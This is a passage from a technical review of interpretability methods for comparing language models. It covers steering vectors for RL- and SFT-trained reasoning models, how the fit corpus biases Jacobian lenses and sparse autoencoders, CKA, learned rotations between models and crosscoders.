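| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
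| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Steering closed about 76% of the gap across three mathematics tests for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract gives 11% for SFT, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on a teacher's traces gives it new ones.

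The controls are good. For ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. The method steered just 5% to 12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs, which leaves little room for the steering itself to supply the answers.

The comparison between the two kinds of training depends mainly on the 32B models, where ORZ and the distilled model share a base model. Venhoff and colleagues also treat the 1.5B models as matched in size, but one of them was trained from the mathematics model, which scores 27 points higher on MATH500 than the other's base model.

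Another explanation, acknowledged in the paper, is that the vectors might be bad at capturing what SFT changes. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, so the model's wording probably stays closer to the base model's, which leaves less for the vectors to capture. R1's style is foreign to Qwen, and a vector could fail to reproduce it even if the base model could already perform the underlying steps.

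Format may also explain some of the recovered gap. The base scores on MATH500 barely change from 7B to 32B, and on the easier GSM8K the 32B base scores below the 7B (about 69% against 71%). The larger model is unlikely to know less arithmetic, so the base models are probably losing points for not answering in the expected way. Ettinger and colleagues mention earlier work in which fixing the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning did. Vectors trained on ORZ's text could be helping partly by correcting the format.

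The 76% average also combines results that differ by model size. On the two harder tests, steering closed over 80% of the gap for the two smaller ORZ models but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. Reinforcement learning may teach larger models more than timing, or a dozen vectors may be too few to describe what a larger model does.

EvoLM also suggests, from behavioral evidence, that reinforcement learning improves the use of existing abilities, at least in a 1B model. As Qi and colleagues continued reinforcement learning past four epochs, their model gave correct answers more consistently on problems it could already solve, but it solved fewer problems at least once in 16 attempts.

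Ward and Venhoff both studied the Llama pair, and their results fit together, although one emphasizes what the base model already had and the other finds that SFT adds something new. The base Llama already had the backtracking signal but didn't use it, and the vectors for reasoning steps barely improved its accuracy, so distillation may have added the mechanism that uses the signal.

*Thinking Sparks!* compared attention heads before and after reasoning training in several model families and also found a difference between methods. SFT and distillation steadily added heads that stayed important. GRPO activated relatively few heads, and training kept or dropped them as the reward rose and fell. The paper calls these heads emergent, but a head could join the circuit because its contribution grew, without learning a new function. Comparing what the head attends to in both models on the same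 text would show whether its function changed.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) gives a broader account. It treats a chain of thought as a path through activation space that switches between a small number of latent states, each with its own pattern of movement. Across four benchmarks and models from 1.5B to 32B parameters, transitions between these states were more sharply differentiated in the reasoning models than in their base models. The study concludes that fine-tuning reorganizes the model's processing as a whole rather than improving individual token choices.

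This effect is hard to separate from the effect of the text itself. A long trace containing planning, calculation, doubt and checking will produce more distinct states than a short answer in any network, so the finding is strongest where both models process the same traces. The study also reports that transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. This shows that the states affect behavior, but also suggests that the base models could already use them, which is close to what Venhoff and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

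Olmo 3 would allow a cleaner test of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero Math and Think SFT both start from the 7B base, and the data for both is public. A researcher could apply the steering method to each and test only on mathematics. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, steering should recover much more of RL-Zero's gain than of Think SFT's. The gap may be smaller than it was for Qwen and R1, because Olmo's midtraining already included the kind of traces that SFT teaches.

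## How do the text and sample size used to fit a tool change the comparison?

Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders have their own parameters, which a researcher estimates by running a model over a sample of text called the fit corpus. If she fits one model's lens on 25 encyclopedia articles and the other's on 1,000 web pages, then runs both models on the same text, her results may differ even where the models don't.

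### Fitting a Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a good example because people have fitted it to many open models with different settings. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to find the words that a middle-layer activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the terms of the last layer:

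*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*) ]

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream after layer *l* at position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. Each entry in the derivative matrix is the rate at which one number in *z* changes as one number in *h*ₗ changes. E is the average over positions and texts, *W* is the output matrix, norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without *J*ₗ, this would be the logit lens.

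The residual stream of Olmo 3 7B has 4,096 numbers at each position. Fitting a lens to it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on one text and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one of the 4,096 numbers in the final residual stream. Backpropagate from it at all positions at once, which gives its sensitivity to every number in every earlier layer.
3. Average these sensitivities over the positions in the text. This produces one row of the matrix for each layer.
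4. Repeat for the other 4,095 numbers to complete the matrices for this text.
5. Do the same for every other text and average the matrices.

Averaging across texts matters because a matrix from a single text mixes an activation's general effect with its particular use in that text. Even after averaging, all of the roughly 16.8 million entries in each layer's matrix depend on the sample.

### Published fits differ

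The quickest way to compare two models would be to download a lens for each. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* offers lenses for 24 checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* and *jspace-lenses* each cover one Qwen model, and *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, covers another. The four fits have little in common:

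| Model | Fit corpus | Texts | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | The Pile | 25 | Skips the first 4 positions; targets the next-to-last layer |
| Qwen3-8B | FineWeb | 1,000 | Skips the first 16 positions; targets the last layer |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | WikiText | 100 | Raw text without a chat template |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Varied prompts | 1,000 | Estimates the matrix from 32 random projections instead of computing every row |

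Another release, *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, fits a Qwen3-4B checkpoint on nothing but mathematics problems.

The Olmo 3 and Qwen3-8B fits both cut texts off at 128 tokens. Olmo's lens averages over at most 3,075 positions and Qwen's over about 111,000, excluding the skipped positions and the last position of each text.

The number of positions skipped at the start of each text can matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for another. A model has little context there, and its activations can distort the average. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, refitting the lens with 0, 16 or 32 skipped positions improved its rankings in early layers by up to a factor of 20. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from skipping the first several tokens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fair comparison therefore needs the same skipping rule for both models, though that rule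 may still suit one of them better.

The target layer is the layer whose residual stream serves as *z*. Gurnee and colleagues used the next-to-last layer for Sonnet 4.5 because including the last one sometimes added noise to the list of words. Both models in the Olmo pair have full attention in the last layer, so stopping at the next-to-last layer leaves out the same kind of layer in each.

Text length limits how far ahead the lens can capture effects. A fit on 128 tokens covers at most the next 127 positions, and every token lies well inside Olmo 3's 4,096-token sliding window. The lens therefore can't capture what happens when a fact drops out of the window, which could matter for someone reading a 14,000-token reasoning trace.

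Mismatched layer numbering is easy to miss. An early version of the Olmo lenses used each layer's input instead of its output, which gives the lens for the neighboring layer. The result matched a published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the error looked like ordinary noise. A researcher who made this mistake with only one of her models might report a small difference between them that came entirely from the numbering. A simple check is whether the matrix at the target layer is exactly the identity, as it should be.

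Some researchers also use a second sample when they read the activations. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to models that take images as well as text. They averaged the activations at the image tokens and checked whether the lens's top ten words included the pictured object's name. The name appeared for 0.8% of images, but for 69.5% when they first subtracted the average activation over a set of reference photographs. A comparison between models would need the same reference set for both.

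### How many texts are enough?

A few texts are enough to fit a lens for some purposes. Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses to Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 texts. They tested how well each lens found a concept that the model needed but didn't write down, such as the middle step of a two-step question. They also measured how much the model's output changed when they removed the lens's direction for that concept. With as few as 10 texts, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction. More texts improved the results modestly.

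Huang and Wang fitted lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 image questions. In each layer, a lens assigns a vector to every token in the vocabulary. Huang and Wang compared how these vectors were arranged in different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. A broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single question, and the results from 100 questions closely resembled those from 1,000.

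Both results are averages, the first over many test questions and the second over the whole vocabulary. They don't show whether two fits would give the same top word for a particular activation, which is what a researcher usually wants to know.

The published lenses for Olmo 3 come with an estimate of how much a lens changes when refitted on fresh text of the same kind. Two lenses for the same checkpoint, fitted on separate sets of 25 documents, had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Lenses for two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, late in training, had a similarity of 0.974. The difference between the checkpoints is therefore only a little larger than the difference between two fits to one checkpoint. If the errors in the two fits are independent, using 100 documents for each would raise the similarity between them from 0.987 to about 0.997.

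These similarities mean little without a correction. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so *J*ₗ is the identity matrix plus the effect of the later layers, and the shared identity matrix makes any two lenses look alike. The lens of a randomly initialized Olmo 3 had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with that of the fully trained model, which fell to 0.008 after subtracting the identity matrix.

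Unequal sample sizes can also favor one model, since a noisier lens tends to produce less readable word lists. A researcher who compares the 25-document Olmo lens with the 1,000-prompt Qwen lens may conclude that Olmo's middle layers contain fewer concepts. Sample sizes also differ within the Qwen3-8B release, which includes a lens fitted on 1,000 prompts but reports layer-by-layer statistics from a pilot lens fitted on 100.

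A Jacobian lens is an average over texts, so anyone who fits one on 1,000 texts can measure refit variation without extra fitting by saving the averages of separate batches and comparing them. The Qwen3-8B lens combines four batches of 250 prompts, fitted in parallel. Comparing these batches would show how much a 250-prompt lens varies, and the combined lens should vary less.

### English and Chinese fits

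More text reduces random error, but it can't remove a difference caused by the kind of text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted Jacobian lenses to Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral, on web text in either English or Chinese. They used two separate sets of 100 texts for each language. They then applied all four lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts and checked how often two lenses ranked different tokens first:

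| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The two same-language rows make this a strong result, because they rule out ordinary sampling error as the main cause.

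On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. With 300 texts per lens instead of 100, the range was 54% to 79%, so the larger sample barely helped. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts, although the two languages share a script. The evidence for Qwen is weaker than for Ministral because He and colleagues fitted only one Qwen lens per language and sample size.

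One prompt used by He and colleagues asks in Chinese for the capital of the United Kingdom. Applied to the same activation at layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fit on English text ranks "London" first and the lens fit on Chinese text ranks 伦敦 (London) first. Gurnee and colleagues had found English words in the middle layers of a model given a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that the model was computing in English. The result from He and colleagues weakens that argument, because the language of the words partly depends on the language of the text used to fit the lens.

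The same problem could easily arise between models. Someone who fits Qwen's lens on Chinese text and Olmo's on English text may find that Qwen "thinks in Chinese" and Olmo "thinks in English", and attribute the difference to their training data.

The difference between two kinds of English text might matter much less than the difference between two languages. Gurnee and colleagues restricted the text used to fit a lens for Sonnet 4.5 in several ways, and none clearly improved the lens's performance. But two lenses can perform equally well on average and still give different results for particular activations, so this finding doesn't show whether lenses fitted on FineWeb and WikiText are interchangeable.

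### Stable geometry, unstable words

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, offer an account of what survives the averaging. Let *v* be a direction in the middle-layer residual stream. The size of its effect in the averaged matrix is the product of three quantities:

‖*Jv*‖ = *a*(*v*) × ρ_τ(*v*) × ρ_c(*v*)

Here *a* is the average size of the effect on the final residual stream. The other two quantities lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction raises a value in the final residual stream in half the texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel and ρ_c is zero, however strong they are in any one text.

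The fit corpus supplies the contexts, so it determines which directions count as consistent. A direction might have one consistent effect across English texts and a slightly different one across Chinese texts. A lens fit on English texts and a lens fit on Chinese texts would then each contain a strong version of that direction, but the two versions would differ.

This also helps explain why Huang and Wang's geometry was so stable, since strong directions with consistent effects should show up in nearly any sample. Some of the pattern probably also arises because neighboring layers share almost all their later layers, which makes their matrices look alike whatever text the researcher uses.

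The top word is much more fragile than cosine similarity because a small change in two close scores can reverse their order. In an invented example, the English lens gives "London" a score of 5.3 and 伦敦 a score of 5.0, while the Chinese lens gives them 5.0 and 5.3. The two pairs of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the top word changes from "London" to 伦敦.

He and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement is of this kind. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the model's output matrix, where each row holds one token's weights. Related tokens such as "London" and 伦敦 can then share features, and each lens's score for a token becomes a sum of feature contributions. At layer 26 of Qwen, the two lenses chose different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores on 75% of prompts. On Ministral, when the top tokens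 differed, the largest contribution came from the same feature about 60% of the time.

So the lenses often produce different words for the same concept, but this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Changing the language also changed how much each feature contributed. On Ministral, the feature contributions from two same-language lenses had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with about 0.70 for an English and a Chinese lens.

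Researchers can reduce the problem by counting groups of words instead of single tokens, including translations if the model is multilingual. They can also repeat the comparison with the logit lens, which needs no fit corpus. On Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' word lists grew more alike in later layers. If a difference between two models appears with both tools at those layers, the fit corpus is unlikely to have caused it.

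### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has more settings than a lens, and its results depend on them more directly. A common version computes

*f* = TopK(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

where *x* is the activation, *f* holds the strength of each feature, and TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction *x̂* comes as close as possible to *x*, on average, over the fit corpus. The SAE therefore does best on whatever is common in that corpus. One fitted on web pages may have few features for mathematics even if the model has many, so a missing feature can reflect the text rather than the model.

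Comparing feature counts is especially risky. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Mamba model with a small transformer, both trained on stock-market data. An earlier version counted 283 features in Mamba and 170 in the transformer that responded selectively to rising, falling or sideways markets, and presented this as a 67% advantage for Mamba. The researchers withdrew the comparison because the inputs to the two SAEs had very different widths.

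Roy and colleagues then trained both SAEs on activations of width 256, with 1,024 features each and *k* set to 32. Mamba had 115 selective features and the transformer had 20, which raised the ratio between them from 1.7 to nearly 6. But the new models also no longer received the inputs that defined the market labels, and Roy and colleagues had switched off a part of the training that taught the models to predict those labels, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from width.

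The new count is also hard to interpret. A classifier using Mamba's SAE features did barely better than chance at identifying market conditions when the labels were independent of the model's inputs. Roy and colleagues therefore report the difference without claiming that either architecture is better. In a separate set of SAEs, they found only 67 active features in Mamba's last layer, so the count of 115 selective features evidently depends on how they trained the SAE or counted features.

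As one control, they trained an SAE on a randomly initialized Mamba, which would be useful in any comparison of this sort. This SAE identified the original market labels nearly as well as the SAE on the trained model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.364 against 0.398. Without this control, they could have mistaken structure that the inputs and the SAE produce by themselves for an effect of training.

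If the two models differ in width, as the Olmo pair does, the researcher can fit one pair of SAEs with the same number of features and another with the same ratio of features to width. If only one pair shows a difference between the models, that difference is probably unreliable. She should also check that both SAEs reconstruct the activations about equally well, because a feature may seem to be missing from one model only because that model's SAE is worse.

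SAEs trained with identical settings still differ from one random seed to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by keeping the activations fixed and changing the seed. He and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their output-matrix SAE three times on Qwen3.5-2B. The features they used had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31 to 0.34 with their closest matches in another run in the larger version, and 0.52 to 0.55 in the version with half as many features.

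The information in these features was mostly still present in other runs. For a typical feature, up to three features from another run together covered 83% to 90% of its most strongly associated tokens. One run may therefore have a single feature for insects where another has separate ones for bees, beetles and mosquitoes.

If a researcher trains one SAE on each model and looks for features without a close match, she will find some even if the models are identical. She therefore needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. If 40% of features lack a match in that baseline and 45% lack one between the models, most of the apparent difference comes from the SAEs.

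### One shared lens or one for each model

For a base model and a reasoning model trained from it, a researcher can use one lens for both or fit one to each. A shared lens keeps the tool fixed, so fitting noise can't create a difference between the models. But *J*ₗ summarizes the later layers, and training changes those too. Let *B* stand for the base model and *R* for the reasoning model. Before normalization, the difference between their readouts with separate lenses is

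*J*_R*h*_R − *J*_B*h*_B = *J*_B(*h*_R − *h*_B) + (*J*_R − *J*_B)*h*_R

The first term is the change in the activation, measured with the base model's lens. The second is the change in how the later layers respond to the activation. A shared lens fitted on the base model captures only the first term.

The second term may be the interesting one. If reasoning training mainly changes how the network uses a direction, as Ward and colleagues found for backtracking, a researcher with a shared lens might see little difference between the models and conclude that training did nothing relevant. With separate lenses, she might find that the same direction leads more strongly to words such as "Wait" after training. But the second term also contains noise from both fits, so she would have to show that it is larger than the variation from refitting. Fitting both lenses on the same texts helps, because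 they then share some of the sampling error.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. To test whether the model still represented false statements as false internally, they counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among a lens's top ten words. They fitted the lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using 24 short reasoning texts.

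At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.013 for false statements and 0.010 for true ones. The model might have stopped treating the statements as false, or fine-tuning might have changed its representation of falsity so that the old lens no longer detected it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens to each fine-tuned model, but the gap between false and true statements was still at most 0.004.

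When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 falsity words, well below the original model's 1.74 but far above zero. The lens could evidently still detect falsity in these models, which makes the near-zero result inside the tag more convincing.

A shared lens worked here because the models all came from one parent and the fine-tuning was fairly narrow. A shared lens can fail after heavier training. Separately pretrained models, such as the Olmo pair, always need separate lenses, fitted on the same texts with the same settings.

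### Fit text that only one model has seen

Fitting a tool to two models on the same texts can still create unequal conditions, because one model may have trained on those texts. For example, a researcher might fit lenses to Pythia and Olmo 3 on documents from the Pile. Pythia trained on the Pile, while Olmo 3 trained on only the documents that also appear in its own training mix.

There seems to be no direct test of how much the choice of text matters, but there are reasons to expect some effect. A model that has memorized a passage may continue it from memory, using different components than it would on new text, so the averaged matrix would partly describe recall. Unfamiliar text, such as Chinese for a model trained on little of it, may instead produce erratic effects, which tend to cancel in the average.

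Text written after both models' training data ends avoids the first problem, though it may cover unusual subjects. For the Olmo pair, the researcher can also search the published mixes and choose documents that appear in neither. To measure the effect directly, she can fit lenses to both models on documents that appear only in one model's mix, and again on similar documents that appear only in the other's.

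### Separating the model from the fit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models of similar ability, A and B, represent the middle step of a two-step question equally clearly. She downloads a lens for A fitted on web pages and a lens for B fitted on mathematics. For each model, she measures how often the unstated middle answer is among the lens's top ten words. The rate is 62% for A and 45% for B, a gap of 17 points.

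To find out where the gap comes from, she fits lenses to both models on both kinds of text, twice each with separate documents and otherwise identical settings. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented:

| | Web-page lenses | Mathematics lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61% and 63% | 49% and 51% |
| Model B | 56% and 58% | 44% and 46% |

Model A leads by 5 points in both columns, each of which compares the models using the same kind of fit text. Within each model's row, lenses fit on web pages lead by 12 points. The original 17-point gap was therefore 5 points from the models and 12 from the lenses. Refits within a cell differ by 2 points, so the choice of documents probably doesn't explain the 5-point gap, though chance differences between training runs still could.

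The two columns won't always agree. Suppose she repeats the experiment with documents that only one of the models has seen:

| | Documents only A trained on | Documents only B trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 59% and 61% | 53% and 55% |
| Model B | 51% and 53% | 57% and 59% |

A leads by 8 points when the lenses are fitted on the first set of documents, but B leads by 4 when they are fitted on the second. Each model scores 6 points higher when its lens is fitted on text it was trained on. The average difference between the models is only 2 points, no larger than the gap between refits. If she had used only the first set, she would have reported a clear advantage for A.

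Each of these experiments needs eight lenses. Fitting one lens to Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card, so eight would take about 88 hours for models of that size. With 1,000 texts per lens, fitting would take about ten times as long. The researcher will usually learn more from eight lenses fitted on 100 texts each than from two fitted on 400 each, because if the two were fitted on different text, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the text.

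## How can the insides of two different models be compared?

A researcher who has fitted her tools to two models in the same way still has to decide what counts as the same thing in both. Training doesn't fix the meaning of the 12th number, or any other, in Olmo 3 7B's residual stream. If she rotated the stream's axes and adjusted every layer to match, the model would produce exactly the same text.

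An invented example with two numbers per word shows why this matters:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees. For each of the words "cat", "dog" and "car", the cosine similarity between A's vector and B's is 0, so comparing them directly shows nothing in common. But within each model, "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, and "dog" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6.

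A fine-tuned model usually keeps roughly the same axes as its parent, so directions in the two models can be compared directly. Ward and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.74 between the backtracking directions in Llama and its reasoning version. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.74 is far above chance.

Separately trained models have unrelated axes, and they may also differ in depth and tokenizer. Researchers usually handle differences in depth by comparing layers at the same relative depth. For example, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched features from the midpoints of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B both have 32 layers and use the same tokenizer, so a comparison only has to account for their different axes and widths.

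### Similarity without matching axes

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities within one model to those within the other. A researcher runs both models on the same *m* inputs and stacks the activations into matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per input. The products *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ then hold the similarity of every pair of inputs in each model. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the rest of the calculation:

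HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*m* − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and *H* = *I* − **11**ᵀ/*m* subtracts the averages. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The second line rescales it to between 0 and 1. *K* and *L* are both *m* × *m*, whatever the width of the models. In the example above, CKA is 1.

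Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that other invertible linear maps can change it, such as those that stretch some directions more than others. CKA therefore depends on both what a model represents and how strongly it represents each thing. For example, suppose two models encode the same 100 independent properties of a text, but the first encodes them all equally strongly, while the second encodes one of them 100 times as strongly as the rest. A probe could read every property from either model, yet their CKA is only about 0.10. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two models that compute the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

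CKA can also overstate similarity. If two models share one very strong direction, their CKA score will be close to 1 even if everything else differs. Language models are at risk of this, since Holmström and colleagues found a layer of Qwen3-8B in which two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. When they used CKA to compare languages within each of 21 models, all the models scored between 0.58 and 0.73. OPT scored 0.58, and Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 119 languages and dialects, scored only 0.63. On the measure they recommend instead, Qwen3-8B scored about four times as high as OPT.

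Small samples also inflate CKA. With 1,000 inputs, random numbers in place of activations would score about 0.80 at the widths of the Olmo pair. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but a debiased version that leaves out each input's similarity to itself is safer.

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types. A low score between a Gated DeltaNet layer and a sliding-window layer is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things. Changes in the score, for example between training checkpoints, are more informative.

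### Learning a rotation

CKA can't tell a researcher which direction in Olmo Hybrid corresponds to a particular direction in Olmo 3. To find out, she can learn a map between them. She collects vectors for the same words in both models, subtracts the averages, and looks for the rotation *R* that brings the first model's vectors closest to the second's. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

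*U*Σ*V*ᵀ = *Y*ᵀ*X*, *R* = *UV*ᵀ

*X* and *Y* now hold the paired word vectors, and the first equation is a singular value decomposition. Because the widths differ, at most 3,840 of Olmo 3's 4,096 dimensions can have a counterpart in Olmo Hybrid.

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it works well only if both models arrange the words in the same shape. An unrestricted linear map can also stretch and shear, so it is more flexible but easier to overfit. Between the Olmo models, it would have about 15.7 million adjustable numbers. If fitted on fewer than 4,096 words, it could usually match them perfectly even with the words in one model shuffled. Researchers should therefore test any learned map on words left out of the fit, and compare it with a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

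### Word directions and their effects

A shared vocabulary lets researchers compare models without learning a map. The Jacobian lens gives every word a direction at each layer, the one that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared these directions in 23 base models from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They fitted all the lenses on passages from WikiText and chose 1,456 words that are single tokens in every family. Within each model, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of words, then used debiased CKA to compare the results between families:

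| What they compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Word directions at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Word directions at late layers | 0.78 |
| Output matrices alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers, with trained output matrices but random weights in the layers | 0.57 |
| Word directions with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

The models agree far more than expected by chance, but much of the agreement is already present in the output matrices. Training the layers raises the score from 0.57 to 0.78.

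For each of 56 pairings of models from different families, Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding one of these rotated directions to the receiving model's middle layers made the intended word its top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own directions.

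Pushing a model toward "dog" also has side effects on other words, and should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across roughly 2,500 other words, the side effects of a rotated direction correlated with those of the receiving model's own direction at 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. Most of its advantage came from rescaling individual axes, so a rotation captures most of the relationship between these models. Rotations fitted on ordinary activations also worked well, so this kind of agreement isn't specific to the Jacobian lens.

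The agreement is only approximate. When two models from different families each used their own direction for the same word, their side effects correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.5. The rotation can find a direction's counterpart in another model, but the two models may still respond differently.

Comparing the effects of interventions this way assumes less than the other methods, because the models' outputs must be comparable but their internals don't have to match. The interventions must also be equally strong, so Murphy and Brostow scaled each one to the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. This scaling would be important for the Olmo pair, whose layers seem to normalize differently.

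Murphy and Brostow also explain why it makes sense to compare angles. If a model could stretch its axes without changing its output, the angles between its word directions would be arbitrary. But RMSNorm, a common normalization step, rescales every vector to the same length. They prove that only a rotation (with uniform scaling) can pass through it without changing what the next layer can read. This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two models should have similar ones.

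### Crosscoders

With the methods above, a researcher either compares whole representations or starts from directions she has already chosen. A crosscoder can find differences she wasn't looking for. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, which works as follows for models A and B:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, *a* and *b*, at each position.
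2. Turn the two activations into one list of feature strengths, *f* = ReLU(*E*_A*a* + *E*_B*b* + *c*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
3. Rebuild both activations from that list. Feature *i* has a vector *u*ᵢ in model A and a vector *v*ᵢ in model B, so the reconstructions, apart from constant terms, are *â* = Σ *f*ᵢ*u*ᵢ and *b̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.
4. Adjust all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

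Loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to use few features.

The two vectors of a feature can have different widths and point in unrelated directions, because they belong together only by being active on the same text. If model A has no use for a feature, *u*ᵢ should shrink toward zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the lengths of their vectors:

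Δᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖*v*ᵢ‖ − ‖*u*ᵢ‖) / max(‖*u*ᵢ‖, ‖*v*ᵢ‖))

A value of 0 means the feature is exclusive to A, 1 means it is exclusive to B, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to Sonnet, and those exclusive to the base model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features, most of them hard to interpret. Most shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

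### How the penalty hid shared features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that the sparsity penalty made many features look exclusive to one model when both models had them. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and classified the 3,176 features with Δ of at least 0.9 as chat-only. The base model also had most of these features.

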